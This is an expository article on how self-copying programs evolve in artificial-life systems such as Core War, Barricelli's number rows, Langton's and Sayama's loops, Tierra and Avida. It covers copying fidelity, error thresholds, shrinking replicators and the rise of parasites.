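# How self-copying programs evolve: the evidence from artificial-life experiments

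## What a digital replicator is and why copying programs evolve

A digital replicator is a pattern or program that brings about copies of itself inside a computer. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in man-made systems, have released replicators into simulated worlds and followed their descendants. Some replicators are shapes on a grid of cells. Others are short programs in a simple machine language that run on a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software and that the programs cannot leave. A replicator's genome is the sequence of instructions or symbols it passes to its offspring. Copying is rarely perfect, usually because the experimenter has arranged for errors, so the descendants come to differ from the original hand-written program.

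### How a program copies itself

The Imp is a self-copying program from 1984, written for Core War, a game in which players write programs that share one memory and try to halt each other. It consists of a single instruction, MOV 0, 1. Addresses in Core War count from the current instruction, as corewar.info's *Imps* explains, so 0 means "here" and 1 means "the next cell". The instruction therefore copies itself one cell forward. Execution then moves to that cell and runs the copy, which does the same, so the Imp moves through memory one cell at a time.

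A longer program has to locate its own beginning and end. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the 80-instruction program that served as the ancestor in the Tierra system. It searches memory for a marker pattern at its beginning and another at its end, then subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a block of free memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A final instruction, DIVIDE, starts the copy running as a separate program. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it does not measure itself again.

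The Imp and Ray's ancestor are both self-copiers, which read their own working code and duplicate it directly. A description-based replicator, the kind that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed, builds its offspring by decoding a stored description and then copies the description as well. Both kinds do more than spread. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye, which spreads throughout water but which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. Their minimal condition for replication is a bounded pattern that goes through some activity of its own and yields any number of copies that go through the same activity. Whether a program can copy itself depends on the rules of its world as well as on its code. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová prove that computing power does not guarantee replication by constructing a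 world that can run any computation but in which nothing can replicate, because each computing element halts as soon as it enters territory that another has marked.

In a genetic algorithm, the best-known use of evolution in computing, the simulator does the copying. The programmer decides how a string of bits will encode a solution to a problem, for example the coefficients of an equation, and writes a "fitness function" to score the strings. The simulator fills a population with random strings, scores each one, copies the better ones into the next generation, flips a few bits and swaps sections between strings. It repeats this cycle until a string scores well enough. Because the strings themselves do nothing, Ray (1997), in *Genetic Algorithms*, classes the process as artificial selection. The strings contain no copying procedure that a mutation could break or speed up, or that a neighbouring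 string could borrow. Most of what makes digital replicators interesting depends on their having such a procedure.

### The conditions for evolution

Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the rule that evolution occurs wherever things replicate, they vary and their offspring inherit the variations, and the variants differ in their success at surviving and multiplying. Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, adds the conditions that resources are finite, so the world has room for only so many individuals, and that generations turn over, because each individual has a limited life.

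Given these conditions, a population needs no fitness function to evolve. If a copying error gives one program a faster copying loop, that program finishes its copies sooner, and they inherit the loop. Because memory is full, the new copies replace slower programs, and after enough generations nearly every program has the faster loop. This is implicit fitness, which is success measured only by how many copies persist. Explicit fitness is a score that the experimenter sets. Under implicit fitness, anything that leaves more copies counts as an improvement, whether it is speed, accuracy, resistance to damage or the use of a neighbour's code. Ray argues for self-replication on this basis. He says that programs that copy themselves will find "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of", while a simulator that does the copying needs criteria written in advance.

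Decades passed before a single system met all the conditions for evolution. Von Neumann's self-replicating machine of the 1940s stayed on paper. In *Self-Replicating Structures*, Reggia, Lohn and Chou (1998) note that the early designs needed tens of thousands of active cells, too many for anyone to simulate their replication. In 1961, programmers at Bell Laboratories devised a contest between self-reproducing programs, whose rules are recorded in *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs*. In its descendant, Core War, programs replicated and competed, but they copied themselves exactly and so could not evolve. In 1990, Steen Rasmussen introduced copying errors in Core World, where the copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction in place of the right one. The programs soon began copying code into one another until, as Ofria and Wilke recount, no proper self-replicator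 survived. Evolution needs well-defined individuals, which Nehaniv's conditions presuppose, and Core World could not keep its programs separate. Programs did evolve in Ray's Tierra, which gave each one a block of memory that no other program could write to and used a machine language in which random changes were less often fatal. In 1993, Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Christoph Adami began work on Avida, which rewards programs with extra processor time for performing computations that the experimenter chooses.

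Avida mixes explicit and implicit fitness. It rewards programs for certain computations, but a program still has to copy itself, and a computation helps its lineage only if the reward outweighs the time spent on it. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports a similar mixture in a population that began as random code for the Z80 microprocessor. Replicators arose, and under added pressure to solve mathematical tasks, the same programs came to both copy themselves and solve the tasks. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction for AI systems that might evolve. Humans impose the criteria and control reproduction in their "breeder" scenarios, while selection arises from the open environment in their "ecosystem" scenarios.

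### How fast a small advantage spreads

Let program A leave w_A surviving offspring per generation and program B leave w_B. After t generations the ratio of their numbers is

N_A(t) / N_B(t) = [N_A(0) / N_B(0)] × (w_A / w_B)^t

Crowding doesn't change the ratio of A to B as long as it removes both kinds at the same rate. If A leaves 5% more offspring than B each generation, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05^100, or about 131, after 100 generations. An advantage of that size can arise easily. For example, when every program receives the same processor time, one that loses 4 of its 80 instructions has 5% less to copy.

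Suppose A begins as one program in 10,000. After 100 generations it makes up a little over 1% of the population, which an experimenter might not notice. After 200 generations it makes up 63%, and after 300 more than 99%. Ofria and Wilke give Avida's speed as 20,000 generations a day for a population of 10,000, on a desktop computer of the time, so the takeover would last about twenty minutes.

### Copying fidelity and the error threshold

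The same arithmetic works against long genomes. If each instruction has a chance u of being miscopied, and the errors are independent, the chance that a genome of L instructions comes through without any error is

F = (1 − u)^L

This is the copying fidelity. In *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, Ofria and Adami use the formula for Avida and run populations at u = 0.0075. In Tierra, Ray usually set the copying error at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. The table compares the Avida rate with the upper end of the Tierra range.

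| Genome length L | Fidelity at u = 0.0075 | Fidelity at u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 98% |
| 80 | 55% | 92% |
| 200 | 22% | 82% |
| 400 | 5% | 67% |

A lineage's success depends on its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that are true copies. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, call this product the replacement rate and give an example with two genotypes. The faster one leaves 3 offspring to the slower one's 2, but loses twice as large a fraction of them to mutation. When the losses are 20% and 10%, the replacement rates are 2.4 and 1.8, and the faster genotype persists. When the losses reach 50% and 25%, both rates are 1.5. With any more mutation, the slower genotype wins and the faster one disappears for good unless a mutation recreates it.

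That crossing point is the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen identified in 1971. Beyond it, selection can no longer maintain the genome that leaves the most offspring, but the population can survive. It goes extinct when even the best replacement rate falls below one. In the example, the slower genotype reaches that point when it loses half its offspring. The favoured genotype is lost gradually, although the terms "threshold" and "error catastrophe" suggest a sudden change. As mutation increases, it becomes steadily rarer among its own mutants until none is left.

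The threshold limits which functions a replicator can keep. If a block of k instructions raises a program's output of offspring by a factor s, selection maintains the block only while s × (1 − u)^k is greater than 1. For small u, this means k must stay below roughly ln(s) / u. The calculation assumes that any error in the block ruins it, that no later error repairs it, and that a program with a ruined block still copies itself at the old rate. At u = 0.0075, a block that doubles the number of offspring can be up to 92 instructions long, but one that adds 5% can be no longer than 6. At u = 0.001, the limit for the 5% block rises to 48. A lineage can therefore lose a function whose benefit outweighs the time it takes, because errors ruin a block of that length too often for selection to maintain it.

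Chemical replicators face the same limit, but their error rate is harder to lower than that of digital replicators, which an experimenter can simply change. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) estimates that the longest polymer that could sustain itself at high mutation rates is around 100 units, far shorter than the smallest known sequence for an error-correcting enzyme. It also reports that no laboratory experiment has yet demonstrated a way past the limit.

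Real genomes also tolerate copying errors better than the bare formula suggests, because many errors do no harm. Ofria and Adami account for this with a second measure, in which the chance that an offspring is as fit as its parent is (1 − u(1 − ν))^L, where ν is the fraction of single changes that leave fitness unaffected. At u = 0.0075, a genome of 100 instructions copies perfectly 47% of the time, but if half of all changes are harmless, 69% of its offspring are as fit as the parent. A replicator's mutational robustness is the degree to which it still works after random changes. At high error rates, robustness can matter more than how fast the replicator copies itself.

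Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, used Avida to repeat earlier contests between fast programs that had evolved under low mutation and slower, more robust ones that had evolved under high mutation. The robust programs won once mutation was high enough, which in populations of 10,000 meant between 0.5 and 3 mutations per genome per copy. This threshold did not correlate with genome length, which ranged from 54 to 272 instructions. Comas and colleagues contrasted the result with Eigen's expectation that longer genomes should tolerate less mutation. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Comas and colleagues counted errors per genome. In the simple model, the threshold measured this way depends on the programs' differences in speed and robustness, not on genome length. If the error rate per instruction is fixed, a limit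 on errors per genome still limits how long a genome can be.

### Drift from design

Evolutionary drift from design is cumulative heritable change away from what the designer wrote, whatever its cause. Biologists use the similar term "genetic drift" for random change in how common the variants in a population are. The growth formula above ignores genetic drift, a serious omission for a single new mutant. If the number of offspring varies randomly around its average (following a Poisson distribution), a lone program with a 5% advantage leaves a lasting lineage only about one time in eleven; otherwise its line dies out by chance. Chance also outweighs advantages much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, so in a population of 3,600, the size that Ofria and Adami used, selection barely acts on a difference of 0.01%.

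Genetic drift can contribute to drift from design by letting harmless or slightly harmful changes spread. Selection can contribute too, and it is the main cause when the programs in a lineage become shorter and faster. Genetic drift can also occur without drift from design. If a designer releases two versions of a program and one dies out by chance, every survivor still runs exactly what the designer wrote.

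In Avida, a lineage can evolve far from the program that founded it. McKinley, Cheng, Ofria and colleagues (2008), in *Harnessing Digital Evolution*, started populations from a program that could only replicate, and rewarded programs for finding the largest identification number in their world and passing it on. In the most common genome of one resulting population, 22 of the 85 instructions served replication, 11 served the task, one served both, and 51 had no effect on what the program did. The program had also acquired a waiting loop that kept it from reproducing until a neighbour sent it a number larger than its own. Nobody designed this dependence on neighbours, and counting changed instructions would not reveal it, so researchers have to judge drift from the original design by behaviour as well as by code.

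### Three questions for every case

Self-copying programs that meet the conditions for evolution will evolve whether or not their designer intended them to, but the conditions don't determine how far a given replicator will change or in what direction.

A parasite is a replicator that depends on the code or processor time of another program, its host, to reproduce. A parasite can drop part of its own copying code, which leaves it less to copy, but it cannot reproduce without hosts.

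The two calculations give reasons to expect lineages to lose functions, since every instruction takes time to copy and can be copied incorrectly. To persist in offspring, a function has to help programs reproduce. Its usefulness to the person who wrote it doesn't count unless that person has found a way to make performing it help the program reproduce.

Programs can evolve ways around the limits experimenters impose, such as caps on genome size, rationed processor time, and penalties or bans on certain behaviour. Each rule changes which variants leave the most copies, and any variant that avoids the penalty while keeping the benefit of breaking the rule will spread like any other improvement. The outermost limit is the virtual machine in which the programs run. Ray chose to use one partly because self-copying code that evolved on real computers might turn into viruses or worms that would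 be hard to eradicate as their genomes kept changing.

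## Self-copying patterns on grids: Barricelli's numbers and Sayama's loops

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed set of states. At each time step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own current state and those of nearby cells, according to a table of rules that is the same across the grid. Most of the automata below have no randomness in their rules, so a given starting pattern has only one possible history. Without copying errors added from outside, heritable variation among replicators in these automata can arise only from the way patterns affect each other.

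### Barricelli's numbers

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli began the first experiments of this kind in 1953, on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He published his report in Italian in 1954. Taylor (2026), in *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, calls it the first published work on computational experiments in artificial life. Taylor has also rewritten the simulation to regenerate the report's figures.

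Barricelli's world was a row of cells, each either empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. Every new row was the next generation. In his first rule, as Barricelli, in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, describes it, each number stayed where it was and also copied itself, n cells to the right for a number n, or to the left if n was negative. The numbers multiplied and competed, but they could never become anything more complex than numbers. He therefore changed the rule so that a number could multiply only in company:

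1. A number n moves n cells along the row (to the left if n is negative).
2. If the cell where it lands held a different number m in the previous generation, a second copy of n appears m cells from where n started. The same test applies to the second copy, so n can multiply several times in one step.
3. If two different numbers land in the same cell, the cell becomes empty.

Suppose cell 10 holds a 5 and cell 15 holds a −3. The 5 moves to cell 15. Because the −3 was there, a second 5 appears three cells to the left of cell 10, in cell 7. The −3 moves to cell 12, which was empty, so no second −3 appears. There are now two 5s, whereas a 5 with no neighbours would only have moved along the row.

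Under this rule the numbers soon settled into repeating groups. One group was 5, −3, 1, −3, a blank, −3, 1 and another blank, and it spread along the row as a unit. When Barricelli deleted numbers at random from five neighbouring copies of a group, the copies together restored the pattern within a few generations, though none could have done so alone. He called the groups "symbioorganisms" and saw them as support for his theory that genes were once independent organisms that joined together.

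That support is weaker than it looks, because Barricelli wrote the rule so that a lone number could not multiply. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, reprogrammed the system and also saw repeating patterns form. *Symbiogenesis*, which reports further work on Barricelli's rules, concludes that interaction between numbers, rather than copying or mutation alone, starts self-replicating structures. The experiments show that cooperating groups form readily when cooperation is the only way to reproduce, but they do not show how often cooperation would arise if it were optional.

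Parasites appeared without anyone designing them. One was the group 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, blank. When it was alone, it lost its numbers one by one until it vanished. Next to the group 1, −1, it reproduced normally while its host gradually disappeared. Barricelli called parasites one of the main difficulties in his experiments, because a parasite often destroyed its host and then died out itself.

To produce new numbers, Barricelli changed the third rule. When two different numbers collided in a previously empty cell, the cell took a new number whose absolute value was the distance between the nearest numbers on either side in the previous row. The new number was negative if those two had opposite signs. The arrangement of the row therefore fully determined the mutations in these runs. In earlier experiments he had used random mutations, with comparable results.

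In rows of 512 cells, evolution usually stopped within a few hundred generations. One simple group filled the row, and because its copies fitted together without producing new numbers, nothing more could change. Other mutation rules led to lasting disorder, apparently because the last surviving group was a parasite that had used up its hosts. Any new group that arose in the disorder was quickly destroyed.

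Barricelli avoided both outcomes by applying different mutation rules in different parts of the row, and by running several rows in parallel and swapping segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. In one such experiment, which lasted 5,000 generations, the groups became longer and more complex. He then placed groups from generation 5,000 beside groups from generation 1,800, and within 27 generations the later groups had taken over the whole row.

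These runs came close to meeting all the conditions for evolution more than thirty years before Tierra. But their individuals were poorly defined, because a group had no boundary and an observer had to decide where one copy ended and the next began. Barricelli also warned that the method would probably fail with any other combination of rules, and he didn't fully understand why his own had worked.

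### How Langton's loop copies itself

Barricelli's groups formed by themselves, but later work on grids mostly began with a replicator that someone had designed. Von Neumann's design used 29 states per cell, and the computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced this to eight, but both machines were enormous because they could build any structure that their instructions described. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, gave up this ability and produced a replicator that fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells.

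The loop is a square ring with an arm sticking out at one corner. Signals travel around the ring at one cell per step, between two walls of "sheath" cells. A "grow" signal lengthens the arm by one cell, and two "turn" signals in a row turn it left. The genome is six grow signals followed by two turn signals. Each signal splits into two copies where the arm leaves the ring. One copy continues around the ring, and the other travels along the arm and takes effect at its tip.

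Each time the genome goes around the loop, it builds one side and one corner of the new loop, so repeating the same short set of instructions four times makes a square. When the tip runs into the arm's own side, the two fuse. Signals then collide at the junction, causing the connecting arm to withdraw and a new arm to sprout from the offspring. The signals left inside the new ring keep circulating and become its genome. After 151 steps there are two identical loops, and the parent starts building another copy on its next side. The loop is a description-based replicator because it uses its signals both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy.

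Langton's loops multiply but can't evolve, because every copy is exact. A loop that has no room for an offspring pulls back its arm and seals the opening with a sheath cell, and its signals disappear one by one as they run into the seal. The empty ring stays there permanently. Langton compared the colony to a coral reef, with a living fringe around a dead core. On a finite grid, the dead rings eventually take up all the space.

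### Loops that die and loops that vary

Hiroki Sayama removed these two obstacles one at a time. *Structurally Dissolvable Self-Reproducing Loop & Evoloop* (Sayama, 1998) describes his first change, which let failed loops disappear. He added a ninth cell state, the "dissolver", which appears when a loop meets a situation that its normal copying cycle does not cover, such as a shortage of space. The dissolver spreads through the connected cells and erases them. Other loops can then build in the cleared space, so generations turn over even on a small grid. The offspring were still exact copies, though, and any loop that strayed from the normal cycle was likely to dissolve.

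The second change produced the "evoloop", which Sayama introduced in *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata* (1999). He revised the rules so that loops could keep working in a wider range of irregular situations, which made heritable variation possible. Crowded loops often run into each other while they are copying, and a collision can alter the stream of signals flowing into an unfinished offspring. The new loop may then close with fewer or more "grow" signals than its parent, or with different spacing between them. Many of these loops fail, but one that still works builds its own offspring from the altered signals and so passes the change to its descendants.

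The evoloop's table has no rule for mutation, only rules for growing, turning, joining and dissolving. Barricelli's mutations were deterministic too, but he wrote a formula for them. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that the starting pattern completely determines the course of evolution, so running the same grid twice produces the same mutations at the same steps. Evolution works equally well whether chance or a strict rule produces the inherited differences.

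The experimenter also no longer sets the rate of copying errors. A loop with clear space around it copies itself exactly, but in a crowd the same loop may produce a variant or die. The error rate therefore depends on how much the loops have crowded the grid.

### Why the smallest loops take over

Sayama's populations evolved towards smaller and smaller loops. The size of a loop is the number of "grow" signals in its genome, which is also the length of the sides it builds. *Sexyloop* (Oros and Nehaniv, 2007) started evoloops from an ancestor of size 13 and ran them for 50,000 steps. On a grid of 400 by 400 cells, by the end size 4 clearly dominated and size 5 had almost disappeared. The change was slower on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, where size 5 was the most common size until about step 40,000, when size 4 became common and size 5 declined. A loop of size 3 or less can't reproduce, because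 its genome has no room for all the signals it needs.

A smaller loop copies itself in fewer steps and takes up less space. The genome of a loop of size n occupies 4n + 4 cells of the ring, so one circuit takes 4n + 4 steps. Building an offspring takes about five circuits, one for the connecting arm and four for the sides, or 20(n + 1) steps in total. This estimate leaves out the time the loops take to separate. For a loop of size 6, such as Langton's, it gives 140 steps, compared with the actual 151. A loop of size n covers (n + 4)² cells, including its walls but not its arm.

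| Size | Steps to copy (approximate) | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 64 |
| 5 | 120 | 81 |
| 8 | 180 | 144 |
| 13 | 280 | 289 |

A size-4 loop can thus make almost three copies in the time a size-13 loop needs for one. Its advantage compounds more slowly than the exponential growth formula for well-mixed programs suggests, because only loops at the edge of a colony have room to reproduce. A colony surrounded by empty space grows roughly with the square of time.

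Small loops gain a further advantage once the grid is full. New space appears only where a loop has dissolved, and the first neighbour to complete an offspring there keeps the space. A small loop needs a smaller gap and has its arm extended for fewer steps, so other loops have less time to hit it. Larger loops get no benefit from their extra cells, because the model has no explicit fitness measure that rewards size. Ray's programs in Tierra also became shorter, for a similar reason.

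Salzberg (2003), in *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata*, sums up the early impression of these experiments as "somewhat disappointing" because on small grids the loops always shrank to the minimum size and evolution then essentially stopped. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, nearly all the evolving replicators built in such worlds end up dominated by one or a few species. Loops with some self-protection stay more diverse, and changing environments may also help, though perhaps not indefinitely.

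### Genetic change that loop size hides

The claim that evolution stopped at size 4 came from a method that recorded only size. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama, in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops*, recorded the full genome of every loop at birth. They wrote each genome as a string of G for a "grow" signal, T for a "turn" signal and C for a spacer cell. Loops of the same size turned out to differ in the order of these symbols. By their estimate, the number of genomes of size n that can reproduce is the binomial coefficient

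C(2n − 2, n − 2)

which is 15 for size 4, 210 for size 6 and more than two billion for size 18. They confirmed by simulation that all the genomes up to size 9 do copy themselves, although some manage it only once in a lifetime.

The 15 genomes of size 4 take about the same time to copy, but they don't compete equally well. Salzberg and colleagues set each against every other on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and measured their shares of the population after 100,000 steps. The average shares differed markedly. Two genomes did especially badly because they soon mutated into others. In a separate run that began with a size-8 ancestor, dominance passed between three size-4 genomes after the loops had reached the minimum size, so evolution continued even though loop size stayed constant.

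It is less certain what the later genomes were better at. Salzberg and colleagues proposed that selection favours loops that form denser colonies. They measured density by fitting a parabola to each colony's early growth. When they fitted the first 2,000 steps, density had a correlation of 0.67 with competitive success, but with three other time windows the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.42. With a sample of 15 genomes, only the 0.67 correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, so the link with density is plausible but not well established.

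### When larger loops persist

Salzberg and colleagues also found a way to prevent the loops from shrinking. Any stretch of genome that runs from a G through the two Ts to the next G, with any number of spacers in between, survived every mutation that led to another working replicator. They observed this rule but did not prove it. A working genome of size n has n − 2 spacers, so a protected stretch with 13 spacers rules out every descendant smaller than size 15.

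They built such a loop and ran it for more than six million steps on a grid of 401 by 401 cells. The limit on size held, but the population did not settle on the smallest size still available. Different species spread and declined, 58 of them able to copy themselves exactly, until the loops died out by chance. Copying times help to explain why the loops did not all shrink to the minimum. By the estimate above, a loop of size 5 takes 20% longer to copy than one of size 4, while a loop of size 16 takes only 6% longer than one of size 15. Because being smaller saved so little time, other differences between genomes had more influence on which ones spread. The population even tended towards larger loops, because mutations more often inserted spacers beside the protected stretch.

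Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cellular automata-based self-replicators in hostile environments*, obtained larger loops without any protected stretch. In hostile surroundings, direct competition between loops no longer favoured the smallest so strongly. They traced the growth mainly to a bias in the variants that loops produce. The rules of the automaton lead from smaller species to larger ones along certain lines of descent, but under ordinary conditions selection removes the larger ones before they can establish themselves. A lineage can thus drift from its design in a consistent direction, even when the change brings no advantage, if mutation is biased and selection is too weak to oppose the bias.

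Oros and Nehaniv changed the outcome by letting loops exchange genes. In the ordinary evoloop, an arm that strikes another loop usually causes the loop to dissolve. In their version, the arm can join the other loop's side and send its signals inside, where they replace some or all of the recipient's genome. Size 4 still won when the transfer had to wait until the start of the recipient's genome reached the junction, but size 5 became dominant when the transfer could begin earlier.

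Oros and Nehaniv confirmed that size-4 loops still copied faster than the size-5 loops that had beaten them. When they extended the runs to 100,000 steps, size 5 persisted on all ten grids and dominated on eight. They could not explain why. One possible reason is that a loop in this world can spread its genes by overwriting a neighbour's, without building an offspring, so copying time matters less.

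In these experiments the ability to exchange genes was built into the rules of the world, so no loop could lose it. In 2009 Oros and Nehaniv made it depend on a gene that a loop could carry or lack. Sayama and Nehaniv report that the ability can persist as the population evolves. Each run began with one loop that had the gene and one that did not. After 50,000 steps, the gene was still present in six of ten runs on grids of 500 by 500 cells and in all ten runs on grids of 1,000 by 1,000.

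Selection may have favoured the gene because it freed stuck arms, so its survival does not show that exchanging genes was useful. An arm that had joined another loop generally stayed stuck unless the gene was there to open the junction. In most runs the winning loops were of size 5, the smallest that could hold the gene, and in those loops it had become a handicap. Their signals filled the whole ring, leaving no gap to mark the end of the genome, so the connection could not dissolve after a transfer. The two loops remained joined until a collision destroyed one of them. Loops this small were nevertheless unlikely to lose the gene, because almost any collision that removed it would also have killed the loop.

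## Tierra: how parasites arose and what followed

Collisions caused mutations in Sayama's loops, but in Rasmussen's Core World, collisions between programs ended replication. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, designed Tierra so that programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it. Parasites appeared within a few million computing steps, and their hosts then changed too.

### Why replication collapsed in Core World

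*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes Core World as a ring of 3,584 memory cells, each holding one of the ten Core War instructions. Up to 220 pointers move around the ring, each marking an instruction to run next. An instruction can write to any cell within a distance the experimenter sets, even if the cell is part of another program. In the paper's listed settings, the copy instruction, MOV, makes an error 5% of the time.

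They seeded some runs with MICE, an eight-instruction replicator that had won the first Core War tournament. At that error rate, only about two thirds of its copies would be correct (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66), even if no other program wrote over them. The copies gradually lost the ability to replicate. Some broke down into short loops that copied a single instruction over and over, overwriting more and more of the memory. In one run, 2,859 of the 3,584 cells ended up holding the same comparison instruction.

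*Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* gives the usual account that the populations died very quickly, which is true of the replicators, but some of these worlds remained active. In one, after about 18 million executed instructions, the memory contained more than 800 copies of MOV and more than 800 of SPL, an instruction that creates an extra pointer. The MOVs mostly copied MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs supplied the pointers to run them. This mixture kept itself going and withstood mutation well. It blended with whatever code it reached, or as Rasmussen and colleagues put it, "Everything that meets has sex!" It had no definite genome and never made a true copy of itself.

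They also blamed the brittleness of the machine language, in which almost any random change to a working program ruined it.

### Tierra's memory and language

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the "soup", usually holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own protected block of memory and can request one more for the offspring it is building. Other programs cannot write to either block, but they can read and run the code in both. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares this arrangement to a cell's semi-permeable membrane.

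To make the language less brittle, Ray kept the number of possible instructions small. Most of Core War's ten basic instructions include one or two numbers, which by Ray's count brings the total number of possible instructions to about 10^11. Tierra has 32, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. None of them contains a number, so a program that needs the number 4 has to make it by setting a register (a slot in its processor that holds a number) to 0, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and doubling the result twice.

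Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program cannot jump to a numbered address. Ray instead used "address by template", which he modelled on the way protein molecules bind to matching surfaces. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when they run but can be combined into markers. When a jump is followed by 0001, the machine searches for the nearest 1110, the same pattern with 0s and 1s swapped, and the program continues from there. The search usually extends 200 to 400 instructions and does not stop at the program's own boundary. If the machine finds no match, it records an error and ignores the jump.

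### Processor time, death and mutation

Each program has its own simulated processor, and a "slicer" gives the processors short turns in rotation. The experimenter can make the length of a turn proportional to L^p, where L is the program's length. The number of steps a program needs to copy itself is roughly proportional to L, so the number of turns it needs is roughly proportional to L^(1 − p). With p = 1, short and long programs reproduce about equally often. With p = 0, all programs get turns of the same length, so a program half as long as another reproduces about twice as often.

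When the memory is about 80% full, a "reaper" starts killing programs at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so older ones tend to die first. Errors move a program up the queue, and successfully executing either of two difficult instructions moves it down. A dead program loses its processor and its claim to its memory, but its code stays in place until something overwrites it.

Mutations have three sources. Copying errors affect between one in 12 and one in 31 offspring of an 80-instruction program. Background mutation flips a bit somewhere in memory about once every 10,000 instructions the system executes. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

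### Inside the ancestor

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor to help him debug the simulator, and gave it no ability except replication. Its instructions, which he numbered from 0 to 79, fall into these parts:

| Instructions | Function |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Marker 1111, the beginning of the program |
| 4–22 | Find the beginning and the end, and subtract to get the length |
| 23–26 | Marker 1101, the start of the reproduction loop |
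| 27–38 | Request memory, call the copy routine, release the offspring, go back to 1101 |
| 39 | Spacer |
| 40–43 | Marker 1100, the start of the copy routine |
| 44–74 | Copy routine |
| 75–78 | Marker 1110, the end of the program |
| 79 | Spacer between this program and the next |

The copy routine uses three registers, which hold the address to copy from, the address to copy to, and the number of instructions left to copy. The routine copies one instruction, moves both addresses forward by one, reduces the count by one and repeats until the count reaches zero. Each instruction takes ten steps to copy, so copying accounts for about 800 of the 813 steps in a normal reproduction. Nothing in the routine refers to the program that contains it, so the routine copies whatever instructions the registers specify.

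A run begins with a single ancestor. After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill 80% of the memory. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes he co-wrote. But complex communities evolved the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

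### How one flipped bit produces a parasite

Instruction 42 is the third symbol in the copy routine's marker, 1100. Ray uses it to illustrate how a parasite can arise. One flipped bit changes the symbol from 0 to 1, and the marker becomes 1110, which is also the marker for the end of the program. The listing of the ancestor shows what happens next:

1. The mutant measures itself by searching forward for 1110. It finds the altered marker at instructions 40–43 before it gets to the real end marker, so it calculates its length as 45 instead of 80.
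2. It requests a block of 45 cells and then calls the copy routine by searching for 1100. Its own routine no longer has that marker, so the search carries on into the neighbouring programs until it finds one that does.
3. The mutant's processor runs the neighbour's routine. Because its registers hold the mutant's address and a length of 45, it copies the mutant's first 45 instructions into the new block. It then returns to the mutant's own code and releases the offspring.
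4. The offspring contains everything up to the false end marker and one instruction beyond it, but no copy routine. It correctly measures itself as 45 instructions long and reproduces as its parent did, through a neighbour.

Ray named this offspring 45aaa. The number is the genome's length, and the letters show the order in which genotypes of that length appeared. It cannot reproduce alone but does so readily beside the ancestor, 80aaa. The mutation works because it both creates a false end marker and removes the copy routine's marker. If the offspring had kept 1100, its call would have led to that marker in its own genome, where no copy routine follows.

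Such a mutation does not take long to occur. At Ray's usual rates, copying errors flip this bit once in 5,000 to 12,500 reproductions, or once every 4 to 10 million executed instructions. Background mutation flips it in one of the 375 programs about once every 8 million instructions. Together, the two kinds of mutation should produce the mutant every 3 to 5 million instructions, which fits Ray's observation that parasites typically begin to appear within the first few million instructions.

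The parasite runs its host's copying code on its own processor, with its own registers and in its own turns, so the host continues undisturbed. It harms the host only by competing for memory and processor time, and its short length helps it compete. It needs about 450 steps to copy its 45 instructions, while the ancestor needs about 800 steps to copy itself, so the parasite can reproduce nearly twice as often when all turns are equally long. This advantage would vanish if turns were proportional to length. The communities in which Ray studied parasites in detail all had the slicer set to favour short programs.

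### Immune hosts and the parasites that overcame them

Some programs with 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed one copy of the parasite 45aaa between two copies of 79aab, the parasite reproduced a little at first but soon died out. With the ancestor as host, parasite and host both persisted, and their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle. In populations that were still evolving, programs of size 79 sometimes remained dominant for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread.

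Ray does not explain what made 79aab resistant. Lehman and colleagues describe the general process, which Ray called "bit-string races": parasites gain from markers that match their hosts' code, and hosts escape when their markers stop matching. A host could therefore protect itself by changing the marker on its copy routine, if it also changed its own call to match. That takes more than one mutation, because a program with only the marker changed would depend on its neighbours' copy routines.

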